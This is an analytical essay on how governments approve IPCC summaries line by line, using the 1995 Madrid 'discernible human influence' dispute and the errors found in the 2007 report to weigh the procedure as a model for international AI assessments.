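# Government approval of IPCC summaries as a model for international AI assessment

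## How governments approve an IPCC summary

Governments commission assessments of climate research through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) founded in 1988. Its authors assess what other scientists have published in cycles of about six to eight years, each producing one numbered set of reports. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II covers impacts and adaptation, and Working Group III covers mitigation, which means limiting emissions. A Synthesis Report then combines their findings. The first set came out in 1990 and helped lead to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty under which countries negotiate over emissions.

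A Working Group's report runs to more than 1,000 pages. Its Summary for Policymakers condenses them to about 30, and ministers and journalists quote mostly from the summary. Before it is published, government delegates go through it line by line, with authors in the room, until nobody objects to any sentence or figure. De Pryck observes in *Governmental Approval* that few other international institutions give member states such control over what they publish. A few, including the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, have copied the procedure. People who design international assessments of artificial intelligence (AI) have had to decide whether to copy it too. Neither the International AI Safety Report nor the scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly established in August 2025 uses line-by-line approval. Whether that was the right choice depends on how the procedure changes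 a scientific text and whether governments then treat the approved text as their own.

### Why the panel is intergovernmental

Before 1988, climate scientists had journals and workshops, and some wrote assessments for national agencies. But they lacked a forum that took stock of the research as a whole and made sure governments considered it together, as O'Reilly, Vardy and colleagues point out in *Inside the IPCC* (2024). Pressure for one grew in the United States during the hot, dry summer of 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress that humans were influencing the climate. According to the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, the head of UNEP, Mostafa Tolba, had already written to the US Secretary of State calling for international action. After much discussion, the US government decided it could support an intergovernmental scientific panel as a first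 step.

Governments could have left the work to a committee of independent scientists, and scholars differ on how to interpret their decision not to. An annotated bibliography from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy cites the view that states created the IPCC to "reassert governmental control" over the scientific process. *Origin and Design*, a history of the panel's founding, describes the intergovernmental form as a gamble, because giving policymakers direct influence over the work put the panel's standing at risk. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala 1997) describes the result as a tightrope walk between scientific soundness and political acceptability. The political scientist Peter Haas is more critical. According to Hannah Hughes, who has studied the IPCC through interviews and observation, he thinks the intergovernmental form stifles the expert community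 inside it.

Hughes's *The Politics of Approval* describes how line-by-line approval grew out of trial and error. For the first report, Sir John Houghton, who led Working Group I, brought a 40-page summary to the approval meeting, and delegates contested every line and sometimes every word. Those 40 pages became a separate "technical summary", and the report's much shorter executive summary became the Summary for Policymakers. Lobbyists for oil and coal companies attended the meeting, as did environmental groups, and both could propose wording. In 1991 the governments agreed principles under which the IPCC "shall use all best endeavours to reach consensus". If it cannot reach consensus, it explains the differing views and records them on request. Line-by-line approval was in the written rules by 1993.

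### What governments control before the session

Governments have several chances to influence a summary before their delegates meet to approve it. For example, the representatives of 194 governments agree on the scope of each assessment, elect its scientific leaders and nominate authors, according to *Climate Change Assessments*, the InterAcademy Partnership's 2010 review of the IPCC's procedures.

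The IPCC's leaders form its Bureau, which includes the chair and the co-chairs of the Working Groups. A separate appendix of IPCC rules covers its election. Governments lobby hard over these posts. Hughes's *A New Assessment Cycle* quotes leaked US embassy cables about the 2008 election, when American diplomats canvassed half a dozen delegations and the IPCC's chair. They wanted Chris Field, an American, as co-chair of Working Group II, and did not want an Iranian candidate beside him. They wrote that an American co-chair "significantly bolsters U.S. interests on climate change". Field won, alongside Vicente Barros of Argentina. Nothing in the cables suggests that Field took instructions from Washington, and most participants regard most Bureau members as independent of their governments.

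Experts next draft an outline, a list of chapter titles and bullet points, at a scoping meeting. Governments then approve it line by line, as they later do with the summary. Hughes calls the approved outline a form of contract between governments and the co-chairs. According to De Pryck, oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed the term "fossil fuel" in outlines. If governments keep a term out of the outline, they can cite its absence when they object to it later. Saudi Arabia made this argument in 2018 against references to national climate pledges in a special report. The outline still leaves authors a good deal of leeway in how they treat each topic.

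Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, but each Working Group's Bureau selects them and may add other experts whose publications it knows (IPCC, 2018). The Bureau has to aim for a spread of views, regions, gender and experience. The authors who draft the summaries still come disproportionately from a few countries. Hughes found that 14 countries supplied 60% of these authors for the fifth and sixth assessments (AR5 and AR6), and that the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom together supplied about a third.

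Experts then comment on the first draft of a report, which governments receive only for information. Governments and experts both comment on the second draft, and governments get a further written round on the summary before the session. Authors must consider the comments but need not accept them, and the IPCC publishes comments and replies once the report is final. From the comments, the drafting team also learns which sentences will meet resistance, and O'Reilly and colleagues found self-censorship common at this stage. In AR6, for instance, Working Group III dropped from its summary a figure on the feasibility of ways to cut emissions, partly because governments had sent hostile comments. Comparing the draft submitted to the session with the approved text does not reveal cuts of this kind.

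### Approval, adoption and acceptance

The IPCC's procedures define three levels of endorsement, and the terms are easy to mix up.

Approval of the Summary for Policymakers means that the text "has been subject to detailed, line by line discussion and agreement". A government may ask to change, delete or add any wording, provided the summary stays consistent with the factual material in the underlying report. Once a Working Group has approved its summary, the full Panel cannot change it, because every government could have attended the Working Group's session. The Panel notes any substantial disagreements and formally accepts the text.

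Adoption applies mainly to the longer part of a Synthesis Report, which runs about 30 to 50 pages. Governments review it section by section, roughly a page at a time, without settling each line. They look for passages that are inconsistent with the report's own summary or the Working Group reports, and the authors revise those passages and bring them back.

Acceptance applies to the underlying report. Governments that accept it declare, without debating it line by line, that it gives "a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of the subject matter". The chapters remain the responsibility of their Lead Authors, and the cover must state that governments have not approved the report "in detail". A government can object to a paragraph during review but has little practical means of removing it at the session because, according to the procedures, the volume and technical detail of a report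 limit what anyone can change there.

After governments accept the chapters, authors may still make changes of substance to them if these are necessary for consistency with the summary, and they must list the changes in writing. The summary can therefore lead to corrections in the chapters it is supposed to condense. Governments also approve the summary before they accept the underlying report, according to an IPCC factsheet revised in January 2024, so the summary's wording is settled first. Readers who trust the approval session can see the later changes as housekeeping, since delegates and authors may have found clearer or more accurate wording, but those who distrust it will see a way for negotiated wording to alter the scientific chapters.

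### One sentence in the approval room

An approval session usually takes about a week in a conference centre, though the Working Group sessions of AR6 took place online and lasted two weeks. Delegations sit in alphabetical order by country. The co-chairs and the authors whose section is under discussion face them from a podium, and the draft text appears on a large screen. On average 111 governments have attended the sessions that approve Synthesis Reports, but far fewer speak. Hughes counted the interventions that the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, a reporting service, recorded at the three Working Group sessions of AR6. The European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of them.

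De Pryck, a political scientist who observed the IPCC's plenaries from 2014 to 2022, drew a flowchart of what can happen to a sentence there. An invented example of such a sentence is "Further warming will cause irreversible losses in some coastal ecosystems (high confidence)." The words in brackets come from the calibrated uncertainty language that the IPCC uses to grade its evidence.

Staff mark the sentence yellow while it is open for discussion. If no delegation asks for the floor, the chair brings down the gavel and the sentence turns green. Otherwise, delegates may ask what "irreversible" covers, for example, or doubt that the finding deserves high confidence. Whatever their motives, they have to argue on grounds the room recognises, such as that the sentence is unclear, unbalanced or prescriptive of policy, and they cannot bring in findings that the underlying report lacks. The authors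 explain the evidence and may accept or refuse the amendment. Often they offer a third wording, which some teams prepare in advance.

If objections remain, the chair's next step depends on how many delegations object. If only a few do, the chair calls a huddle, an informal meeting at the back of the hall or in a corridor. If many do, the chair sets up a contact group, a formal meeting in a separate room. Two delegates, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, co-chair the group and are expected to stay neutral and find agreement. Contact groups can last for days and generally work in English without interpreters. Delegates question the authors about terms, send photographs of proposed wording to their capitals, and sometimes telephone a minister. Authors may leave the room to redraft among themselves.

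Any wording that a smaller meeting produces goes back to the plenary, where even delegations that missed the meeting can object. Some delegations stay away as a tactic, but for others absence is a handicap. Of the 177 countries that Hughes found at one or more Synthesis Report approvals, 104 typically sent a single delegate, who cannot attend simultaneous meetings.

There are now three possible outcomes. Delegations may fall silent, which the chair takes as agreement. They may agree to delete the sentence, as they did with several figures in Berlin in 2014. Or the sentence stays, and the IPCC records the disagreement in a footnote or in the report of the session. Formally, a single country cannot block a sentence, because the others can approve it with the dissent on record. In practice, the IPCC is reluctant to do this. Governments dislike seeing their names in a footnote, and O'Reilly and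 colleagues describe the footnote as a dreaded threat because it makes the lack of consensus public. Both a lone objector and the other delegations are therefore under pressure to settle. When delegations split into large camps, it is easier to delete the sentence.

Long overruns add to that pressure. Working Group III's 2022 session finished more than 40 hours late, and the 2023 Synthesis Report session 49 hours late, by which time many delegates from developing countries had gone home. One author told O'Reilly's team that "at 4 am you just say yes". Another believed that some governments held up the text on purpose, knowing that tired people would give them what they wanted. That is a guess about motives, though Hughes also lists delay among the delegates' tactics.

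### What the authors can refuse

Under the written rules, the scientists in charge of each chapter, called Coordinating Lead Authors, "should be consulted" so that the summary matches the main report. People in the sessions like to go further and say that authors "hold the pen". Authors have power because an approved summary is by definition consistent with the chapters. A sentence that they disown would undermine the approval, and De Pryck judges that the IPCC could not accept one without exposing itself to severe criticism. Authors can also threaten to leave. The philosopher John Broome, who worked on the 2014 Synthesis Report, recalled that governments were close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice when its authors threatened to resign. The delegates became "suddenly more cooperative", and the two sides reached agreement the next day.

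The authors' power to keep unsupported statements out of the summary is much less useful for protecting supported ones. If governments agree to drop a well-founded sentence, the procedures give the authors no formal way to keep it. The finding remains in the chapters and often in the technical summary, where fewer people will see it.

Authors also have trouble deciding exactly which wording changes to refuse. A long chapter supports many true sentences, and the evidence alone does not settle which should come first or how many caveats each needs. O'Reilly and colleagues call the line between faithful and unfaithful wording blurry, especially in the social sciences, where findings depend on context. One of their interviewees thought that governments had pressed the team into moderating conclusions that the evidence supported, and wondered whether "I gave in too much". Another found that the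 negotiations had brought the text back closer to the nuanced, "less punchy" version they had first written.

### Two claims about what approval does

Defenders of the procedure say that it gives governments ownership of the findings. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a United Nations summit in 2009 that all governments had approved the latest report and "therefore have full ownership of its contents". Field and Barros, the two co-chairs elected in 2008, wrote in 2015 that approval sessions "generate broadly shared ownership of scientific knowledge on climate change". The reasoning is that many of the delegates who approve a summary also negotiate in the UNFCCC, where they can hardly dispute a sentence they have already agreed to. The IPCC argues in its factsheet that line-by-line discussion makes the statements more direct and less ambiguous. De Pryck, who is not an uncritical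 defender of the procedure, agrees that most government comments make the summary clearer, and that some bring abstract statements back to reality.

Houghton made a bolder claim in 2007, when he wrote that "no changes were made" to summaries "for political or ideological reasons". A single clear counterexample would refute it. Whether approval gives governments ownership of a summary is harder to test, because that depends on what they do in later years. It is also unclear how many governments share that ownership. If some thirty governments do most of the talking, the others' ownership rests largely on their not having objected.

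De Pryck, Hughes and O'Reilly's team hold that governments use approval to influence which supported findings reach the summary and how plainly it states them. They do not accuse delegates of inserting falsehoods. Hughes treats the session as an extension of the UNFCCC talks, in which delegates fight hardest over sentences that bear on who has to cut emissions. O'Reilly and colleagues see a risk of "least-common denominator generalities". Their evidence is close-up and extensive, with more than 200 interviews over five years, but much of it is authors' recollections, and authors naturally remember the arguments they lost.

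Hughes also points out that rich countries supply most of the drafting authors, so their framing of climate change is in the text before any delegate sees it. Developing countries can contest that framing in the approval session. An author whom O'Reilly's team interviewed similarly said that these countries play a bigger role during approval because they have less ability to shape the report during drafting. On this account, government influence corrects one slant even where it introduces another.

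Both claims can be true, and the design of the process gives some reason to expect it. Scientists will trust a summary if its wording follows the evidence, regardless of who dislikes the result. Governments will regard it as theirs if they had a real chance to change it. Most sentences can meet both conditions, because scientists and governments both benefit from clearer wording. The conditions conflict over findings that affect a country's negotiating position, such as how to group countries by income, and those are often the findings negotiators would find most useful. If every objection to such findings failed, governments would have little reason to feel bound by the text, but when an objection succeeds for political reasons, scientists have grounds to trust the text less. De Pryck describes two ideas of consensus that coexist in the IPCC, one that narrows the text to its most robust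 conclusions and one that makes room for every party's concerns.

Under the IPCC's arrangement, authors keep control of the chapters and governments approve the summary. This works as long as readers keep the two texts apart. But authors know, as one told Hughes, that in most cases only reviewers, peers and students read a whole chapter. Nearly everyone else relies on the summary for the science, and where it disagrees with a chapter, the rules allow authors to change the chapter to match.

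## Madrid 1995: the chapter changed to match the summary

In 1996 the IPCC had to defend a chapter that its lead author had revised after governments approved the summary. The chapter was part of the Working Group I report for the second assessment. Delegates approved that report's summary in Madrid on 27–29 November 1995, including its best-known finding, that "the balance of evidence suggests" a "discernible human influence on global climate".

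In 1990, the IPCC had expected that nobody would detect a human influence on the climate with certainty for a decade or more. Chapter 8, led by the American climate scientist Benjamin Santer, reviewed the newer evidence on detection (showing that an observed change is unusual against natural variability) and attribution (showing what caused it). *The 1995 IPCC Report* (Edwards and Schneider, 1997) explains what had changed since 1990. Climate models that included only carbon dioxide had predicted about twice the measured warming. Modellers then added sulphate aerosols, particles from burning coal and oil that cool mainly the Northern Hemisphere, and the simulated pattern of warming resembled the observed one more and more closely over time. Taken alone, the match still had roughly a 10% chance of being random.

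### How the sentence reached its final form

Delegates from 96 countries came to Madrid, with 28 of the report's scientists and 14 representatives of non-governmental organisations. Houghton, who co-chaired the session and described it in the journal *Nature* in 2008, names Saudi Arabia and Kuwait as the leaders of a small group that wanted more emphasis on uncertainty. Trenberth, a lead author, names the same two states in *Some impressions of the IPCC Working Group I 1995 Final (Fifth) Plenary* and recalls majorities of 93 to 2 against them. Opposition to chapter 8 itself was wider. Edwards and Schneider mention objections from oil exporters and poorer countries, and Kenya's only delegate moved to drop the chapter from the report.

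Industry lobbyists also attended, including the Global Climate Coalition, which represented energy companies and other businesses opposed to early emissions cuts. Houghton asked observers to leave the floor to governments, according to *The Politics of Approval*. But Edwards and Schneider write that Saudi delegates often objected soon after the coalition's representative had passed them notes. The Independent's *Global warming is here, experts agree* reported that both oil states relied heavily on briefings from two American lobby groups.

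According to the draft summary, studies of warming patterns provided "more convincing evidence" of a human effect. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait asked for "some preliminary evidence" instead. They could point to the draft of chapter 8, which had used the word "preliminary" for these studies. After an hour and a half, the meeting settled on "more convincing recent evidence", with a footnote recording the two states' dissent. They later asked the IPCC to withdraw the footnote.

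The sentence on human influence took over an hour more. The draft read, "The balance of evidence suggests human influence on global climate." Saudi Arabia thought "balance of evidence" far too strong. Delegates tried "weight" and "preponderance", and considered calling the influence appreciable, detectable or measurable. At a late stage the British delegate proposed "discernible", to applause. A government delegate therefore chose the adjective that people remember, but the claim was already in the scientists' draft and was about as strong after the session as before it.

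The chair had meanwhile set up a drafting group to revise both chapter 8 and the matching part of the summary. Delegates from more than half a dozen countries met for most of a day with about as many of the chapter's authors. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist in the group, sat beside the Kenyan delegate and explained the models and statistics to him. Saudi Arabia sent nobody to the group, and when its delegates objected to the revised text in the plenary, Santer asked why. The head of the delegation answered that it was small. The Kenyan delegate then said that he had attended even though he was his country's only delegate, and that he now had no objection to the chapter. By Schneider's account, this stopped the opposition from spreading, though he reconstructed the exchange from memory and had a stake in the outcome.

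Participants disagree about how well the session ended. Houghton remembered finishing at twenty past midnight with no unsatisfactory compromises and a text clearer than the draft. By Trenberth's account, the interpreters left at about 8 p.m., many delegates followed, and only about 30% of the countries remained at the end. He wrote that Houghton "panicked" and in the last hours accepted the Saudi wording throughout, despite overwhelming support for alternatives. For example, most people in the room favoured Trenberth's proposed heading, "Anthropogenic aerosols tend to mask global warming", but the approved heading was that they "tend to produce negative radiative forcings", which is true but means little to a minister. The American delegation formally recorded its disappointment with how the chair had run the meeting and with the disregard for the lead authors.

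Trenberth had lost some of these arguments, which may have coloured his account, but the account is hard to reconcile with Houghton's later claim that no summary had ever changed for political reasons. The sentence on human influence remained, but some of the plain language around it was removed.

### What Santer changed after the session

Santer spent two days in an English hotel room going through the comments that had arrived between 9 October, the date on the draft sent to delegates, and the end of the Madrid meeting. He told Physics Today that he delivered the revised chapter before the full Panel met in Rome on 11–15 December. The Panel accepted the whole report at that meeting. Nobody else reviewed the final version of the chapter.

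Santer had been asked to change chapter 8. Before the Madrid meeting, several governments, particularly the United States, had complained that its opening summary did not quite agree with the conclusions at the end. It was also the only chapter in the volume with a summary in both places. In *Revisions to Chapter 8* (1996), an email to his fellow authors, Santer explained that he had removed the concluding summary and moved about half of its content into the section before it. He had also rewritten a passage that had conflated detection and attribution.

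### The accusation and the reply

The printed report came out in May 1996, and the Global Climate Coalition sent journalists a nine-page analysis, *The IPCC: Institutionalized "Scientific Cleansing"* (1996). The coalition argued that the Working Group had accepted the chapters in Madrid and that the 1993 rules allowed no changes after acceptance. Because the changes removed doubts about human influence, it concluded that they were meant to bring the science into line with a political text.

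The coalition also anticipated the defence that Houghton had announced the authors would "conform" the chapters to the approved summary. It replied that he did so after midnight, when most delegates had gone, and that a Working Group could not in any case alter rules the full Panel had adopted.

Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, made the charge famous on 12 June with *A Major Deception on Global Warming* in the Wall Street Journal. He wrote that he had never witnessed "a more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process" and held Santer responsible. Seitz had neither attended the meetings nor contacted Santer or the IPCC's officers. His article appeared weeks before a UNFCCC conference in Geneva, where the United States supported binding emissions targets and quoted the new report at length.

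The newspaper printed two replies on 25 June, one of them cut by more than half. The American Meteorological Society and UCAR's *An open letter to Ben Santer* (1996) reproduces both in full. Santer and 40 other scientists wrote that IPCC procedures had required him to respond to the comments, and that the chapter's conclusion had not changed. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's chair, wrote jointly with Houghton and Houghton's co-chair, Luiz Gylvan Meira Filho. They said that Seitz had mistaken the October draft for the final text, and that the Madrid plenary had accepted the chapters subject to revision in light of its discussions. They also quoted the US government's comments from before the meeting, which asked that the authors "be prevailed upon to modify their text in an appropriate manner" after Madrid.

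That quotation helps the authors on procedure, because it shows that at least one government expected the chapters to remain open. It is also awkward for them, because the United States was about to change its climate policy and was asking for changes to a chapter that governments are not supposed to edit. As far as the letters show, the United States asked for consistency and did not supply any wording.

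### What the drafts support

Edwards and Schneider found that the 1993 rules neither allowed nor prohibited changes after acceptance, and did not define when a chapter became final. The text therefore supports neither Santer's position that the rules required the changes nor the coalition's position that they forbade them. Schneider had co-signed Santer's letter, so his and Edwards's concession that the critics' reading was "not, therefore, completely implausible" carries more weight than their defence of the chapter's authors. Still, Houghton had authorised the changes, the drafting group had worked on the chapter as well as the summary, and no member government took up the complaint. Governments did dispute the finding itself. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that negotiators in the UNFCCC's scientific advisory body needed a weekend to agree on how to describe their differences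 over it.

Santer and the coalition each quoted passages from the October draft and the published chapter, which makes it possible to compare them.

| Subject | October 1995 draft | Published chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Overall conclusion | The results "point towards a human influence on climate" | Almost the same words |
| When scientists will detect and attribute human-made change | "We do not know" | The answer "must be subjective"; some scientists think no answer is possible, others think detection has already happened |
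| Whether attribution has happened | "Few if any" would argue that "unambiguous attribution" had occurred | "Few" would argue that "completely unambiguous attribution" had occurred |
| Size of the human effect | No study had quantified it | Pattern-based studies had not been able to quantify it |
| Existing attribution studies | None had "positively attributed all or part" of the change to human causes | Deleted, according to the coalition |

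The conclusion did not change, and several of the caveats survived in other words. The press coverage also made the cuts look worse than they were. *Energy Daily*, the trade newsletter that first reported the story, quoted "We do not know" beside the sentence that replaced it, but left out the part in which some scientists say the question has no answer yet. But doubts about attribution did become milder. Saying that few people would claim "completely unambiguous" attribution concedes less than saying that few would claim "unambiguous" attribution, because the standard is higher. *Nature* judged the coalition's analysis politically motivated and generally false, yet its editorial found that the revisions may have produced "a subtle shift" in favour of the report's broad conclusions. That seems a fair reading of the table, although the coalition chose most of the passages in it.

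At least one word in the published chapter probably came from the negotiated summary. The chapter concluded, as quoted in Physics Today, that the evidence "now points towards a discernible human influence on global climate". By Houghton's account, "discernible" had been added to the summary at the British delegate's suggestion. It is hard to call this a distortion, because the draft chapter already pointed towards a human influence, but it is the kind of change a suspicious reader would look for.

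The IPCC's explanations added to the dispute. In their letters, Santer and the IPCC's officers gave review comments and clarity as the reasons for the changes. According to a critic's rejoinder archived with Seitz's article, IPCC officials had told *Nature* that the aim was to make the chapter conform to the summary. The critic asked whether a summary should instead conform to the report. It should, and governments certify that it does when they approve it. But the chapter's opening and closing passages disagreed, so no summary could have matched both. The coalition thought the disagreement should have stayed, since the rules told authors to describe differing views. Santer's rewritten passage on timing does describe them, arguably better than "We do not know" did.

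The political pressure that participants describe in Madrid came mostly from states that wanted a weaker finding. The revisions went against those states, so it is unlikely that the authors were giving in to their lobbying, but critics could still suspect that other governments had influenced them. If the chapter had been left alone, opponents could have gone on quoting its cautious passages against the summary, as Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had done with "preliminary". Once Santer revised those passages, opponents quoted the deletions. If the two states had won their wording, the practice of bringing chapters into line with the summary would have put the authors under pressure to add doubts they did not hold.

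### The rules the IPCC tightened

Edwards and Schneider concluded in 1997 that the IPCC needed more explicit rules, but warned that too many would stifle the science. The Panel adopted revised procedures in San José in April 1999, according to the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval and Publication* (2018), and has amended them several times since. The procedures cover the gaps that the dispute over chapter 8 had exposed, though their text does not link them to it.

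Under these procedures, the Panel receives the authors' written list of late changes to a chapter when it decides whether to accept the summary. In 1996 the only such list came from the coalition, which could choose what to include. Each chapter now normally has two Review Editors, who do not help write it and whom the authors consult on the final draft, whereas Santer had weighed the late comments himself. The IPCC also keeps all written review comments in an open archive for at least five years, so outsiders can check whether a change responded to a reviewer's comment.

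The reform made late changes visible but, apart from minor editing, limited them to those needed for consistency with the summary. Santer had cut a redundant section and clarified passages that had confused delegates, and these changes probably would not all be allowed under the later wording. The rules still allow a chapter to be changed to agree with a text that governments have negotiated, which is what the coalition had accused him of doing.

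## The errors in the 2007 report and how they passed review

The IPCC wrote its fourth assessment (AR4), published in 2007, under the tightened procedures, with Review Editors for each chapter and an archive of review comments. In January 2010 the press nevertheless reported two plain errors in the Working Group II report, one about Himalayan glaciers and one about the Netherlands. Critics soon questioned other passages. Authors or their sources made these errors and reviewers let them through, whereas the argument in Madrid had been about wording that governments and scientists negotiated. Governments discussed few of the errors, because most were in chapters that governments accept without debate.

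The fullest account is *Assessing an IPCC assessment* (2010), an audit by the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (PBL), which advises the Dutch government. The Dutch parliament had asked for the audit. The auditors called a statement an error if it needed correction or reassessment. They made a comment if they could not see how the IPCC authors had supported a statement, or thought the support poor. They rated a problem major if it significantly changed what readers would conclude about food, water, ecosystems, coasts or health.

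| Claim in AR4 | Where it stood | Did governments approve it line by line? | PBL's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035 | Asia chapter; a related figure in the Technical Summary | No | Major error |
| African rain-fed yields could fall by up to 50% by 2020 | Africa chapter; summaries of Working Group II and the Synthesis Report | Yes, in both summaries | Major comment |
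| Climate change will expose 75 to 250 million Africans to more water stress by 2020 | Africa chapter; the same two summaries | Yes, in both summaries | Minor error |
| South African fisheries could lose 50–60% of their productivity | Africa chapter | No | Major error |
| 55% of the Netherlands lies below sea level | Europe chapter | No | Major error |
| Up to 40% of Amazonian forest could react drastically to slightly less rain | Latin America chapter | No | Minor comment |

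### Where the year 2035 came from

The Asia chapter stated that, if the Earth kept warming at the current rate, the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner" was very high. The next sentence contradicted this, stating that the glaciers would probably shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The figure of 500,000 was also far too large. Himalayan glaciers cover about 30,000 square kilometres, and the first sentence of the same section gave that area correctly, as three million hectares.

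The auditors traced each sentence to its source. The year 2035 came from a 2005 report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 *New Scientist* article about an unpublished study by S. I. Hasnain. That study gives no date for the glaciers' disappearance. The figures for the shrinking area came from a 1996 UNESCO publication, in which V. M. Kotlyakov roughly estimated how far the world's glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink by 2350. Somebody seems to have turned 2350 into 2035 and applied a worldwide estimate to one mountain range.

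The glaciers would have had to melt about 25 times as fast as they did between 1960 and 1999 to vanish by 2035. PBL estimated that they were losing between 0.1% and 0.5% of their area each year. At the higher rate, about a seventh of the area would disappear between 2007 and 2035. Working Group I made no explicit statement about Himalayan glaciers in its summaries, so comparing the two groups' summaries would not have revealed a conflict.

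IPCC rules allowed the authors to cite WWF. The IPCC accepts grey literature, meaning sources not published in peer-reviewed journals, because much of what people know about local impacts appears only in reports by agencies and other organisations. In the third assessment, journal articles made up 84% of Working Group I's references but only 59% of Working Group II's. Authors who use grey literature must judge its quality, give the co-chairs a copy and mark the source in the reference list. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, a body of science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures, and its committee found that few sources in AR4 were marked this way. In the glacier case, the WWF report cited a magazine, and apparently none of the authors checked the magazine's source.

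### The comments on the glacier passage

Because the IPCC had kept the review comments, the InterAcademy Council could reconstruct how the passage passed two rounds of review. Six experts reviewed this section of the first draft, and none criticised it. Experts made 12 comments on the section in the second draft, two of them about the claim itself.

David Saltz of Ben Gurion University asked how 100,000 square kilometres could remain when the writing team had just said that the glaciers would disappear. The team noted "Missed to clarify this one" and left both sentences as they were. Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University doubted that the claim held for the very large glaciers of the Karakoram, in the west of the region. She pointed to a 2005 paper by Hewitt, who had found glaciers there expanding, and to two papers of her own, one of them still in press. The team replied that it "was unable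 to get hold of the suggested references" and would consider them for the final version, but the final version did not change. Clair Hanson of the Working Group's support unit complained that the section had only one reference, and the team answered that it had added more.

Neither Saltz nor Fowler wrote that 2035 was impossible. But to answer Saltz, the authors would have had to choose between two incompatible figures, and they could hardly have done that without going back to their sources. IPCC staff had also noticed that the sourcing was thin. The review committee blamed the authors for not weighing the comments, and the Review Editors for not insisting that they did. Both groups were short of time. The Asia team received 882 expert comments on its first draft, and 526 from experts and 145 from governments on its second. The three Working Groups together had to answer about 90,000 comments.

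The draft summary evidently contained a version of the claim too, because the Indian government objected to it there. The government called it "a very drastic conclusion" and asked the authors to supply a reference or delete it. The writing team replied that it had removed the boxes from the summary and cut the text to eight to ten lines for each region or sector. In the final summary, governments approved a much vaguer statement, that melting glaciers would increase flooding and rock avalanches and affect water resources "within the next two to three decades". PBL judged this broadly correct, though the effect on water supplies over that period was very likely to be small.

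India's comment was the most useful that any reviewer made on the passage, but the chapter did not reflect it. In its reply, the team mentioned shortening but gave no sign that anyone had looked into the evidence. The Technical Summary, which governments do not approve line by line, also kept a similar claim that the glaciers could shrink to 100,000 square kilometres by the 2030s.

In Madrid, authors had rewritten a chapter to agree with the approved summary. In the 2007 report, the chapter and the summary differed, and no rule required anyone to reconcile them, because the IPCC's consistency test covers only what the summary contains. A chapter can therefore keep a claim that governments or authors leave out of the summary.

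### African harvests in the approved text

Governments approved the claim about African harvests in Working Group II's summary, which said that in some African countries "yields from rain-fed agriculture could be reduced by up to 50%" by 2020. The summary gave the passage high confidence, which on the IPCC's scale meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. A few months later, governments approved almost the same sentence in the summary of the Synthesis Report.

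The 2007 report based its 2020 projection for African crop yields on a 2003 paper by Ali Agoumi for the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a research organisation. Agoumi cited some project studies that PBL's auditors could not find, along with reports that Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia had submitted under the UNFCCC. Only Morocco's report gave a figure for 2020, and it covered only cereals. It projected that yields might fall by 50% in dry years and 10% in normal ones. The report relied on a national study from 2001, which neither the auditors nor the IPCC's authors could produce.

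The summaries dropped the references to dry years, cereals and Morocco, so a reader could easily take the figure to mean that average harvests would halve. Working Group II's summary at least introduced the passage with a sentence on "climate variability and change". The Synthesis Report put the sentence on yields first, and neither that sentence nor the ones after it mentioned variability.

The IPCC's authors defended the 50% figure when the auditors asked about it, saying that the three countries have similar climates and that cereals are the only crops farmers there grow without irrigation. European statistics showed that yields had dropped by almost 70% in individual years between 2000 and 2006, so a 50% loss in a bad year is entirely plausible. But those statistics also weaken the sentence as a finding about climate change, because farmers were already having worse years than the one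 it projected. The InterAcademy Council's reviewers said that "up to" makes the statement almost impossible to refute. A smaller loss, or none, would also fit it. The reviewers thought the high-confidence label hid how little evidence there was.

The sentence had also not gone through expert review. It seems to have been added to the Africa chapter after reviewers had returned their comments on the second draft, and the auditors found no comment that could have prompted the addition. Governments were then the last outside readers who could question it. They did not stop it, perhaps because approval checks whether a sentence agrees with the chapter, and this one did. A Moroccan delegate who knew the national report might have recognised the figure and recalled that it described dry years. But the sentence referred only to "some countries", so no delegation had a particular reason to check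 it against its own records.

### The Dutch figure and the Amazon

The error about the Netherlands came from PBL itself, which had supplied the text in 2005. Its contributor meant that 55% of the country is prone to flooding. Only 26% lies below sea level, and the other 29% is at risk of river flooding. After the news about the glaciers, a journalist at the Dutch weekly *Vrij Nederland* checked what the IPCC had written about his country and found the mistake. Even if the sentence had been in the summary, Dutch delegates might not have caught it, since their own transport ministry wrote in 2007 that about 60% of the country lay below sea level.

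The 2007 report cited a WWF report on forest fires for its claim that up to 40% of the Amazon forest could react drastically to a slight drop in rainfall. The WWF report relied mainly on a 1999 article in *Nature* about logging and fire. PBL thought the 2007 report should have cited peer-reviewed studies of how the Amazon responds to climate change, which existed at the time. The approved summaries had a different sentence on the Amazon, about savanna gradually replacing forest in the east, and the auditors found full support for it.

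### What the audit covered and found

PBL was an awkward choice of auditor because it had supplied one of the errors, contributed authors to several IPCC assessments, and housed the support unit of Working Group III. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences therefore supervised the audit.

Its analysts started with 32 statements in the summary of the Synthesis Report, four for each of eight world regions. They traced each one through Working Group II's summary, the Technical Summary and the regional chapter to the literature it cited, and in some cases to the sources behind that literature. They sent their draft findings to the IPCC's authors, who could often explain how they had arrived at a number. For a month the agency also invited experts in the Netherlands to report errors through a website. It received 40 submissions, most of them about Working Group I, which the audit did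 not cover.

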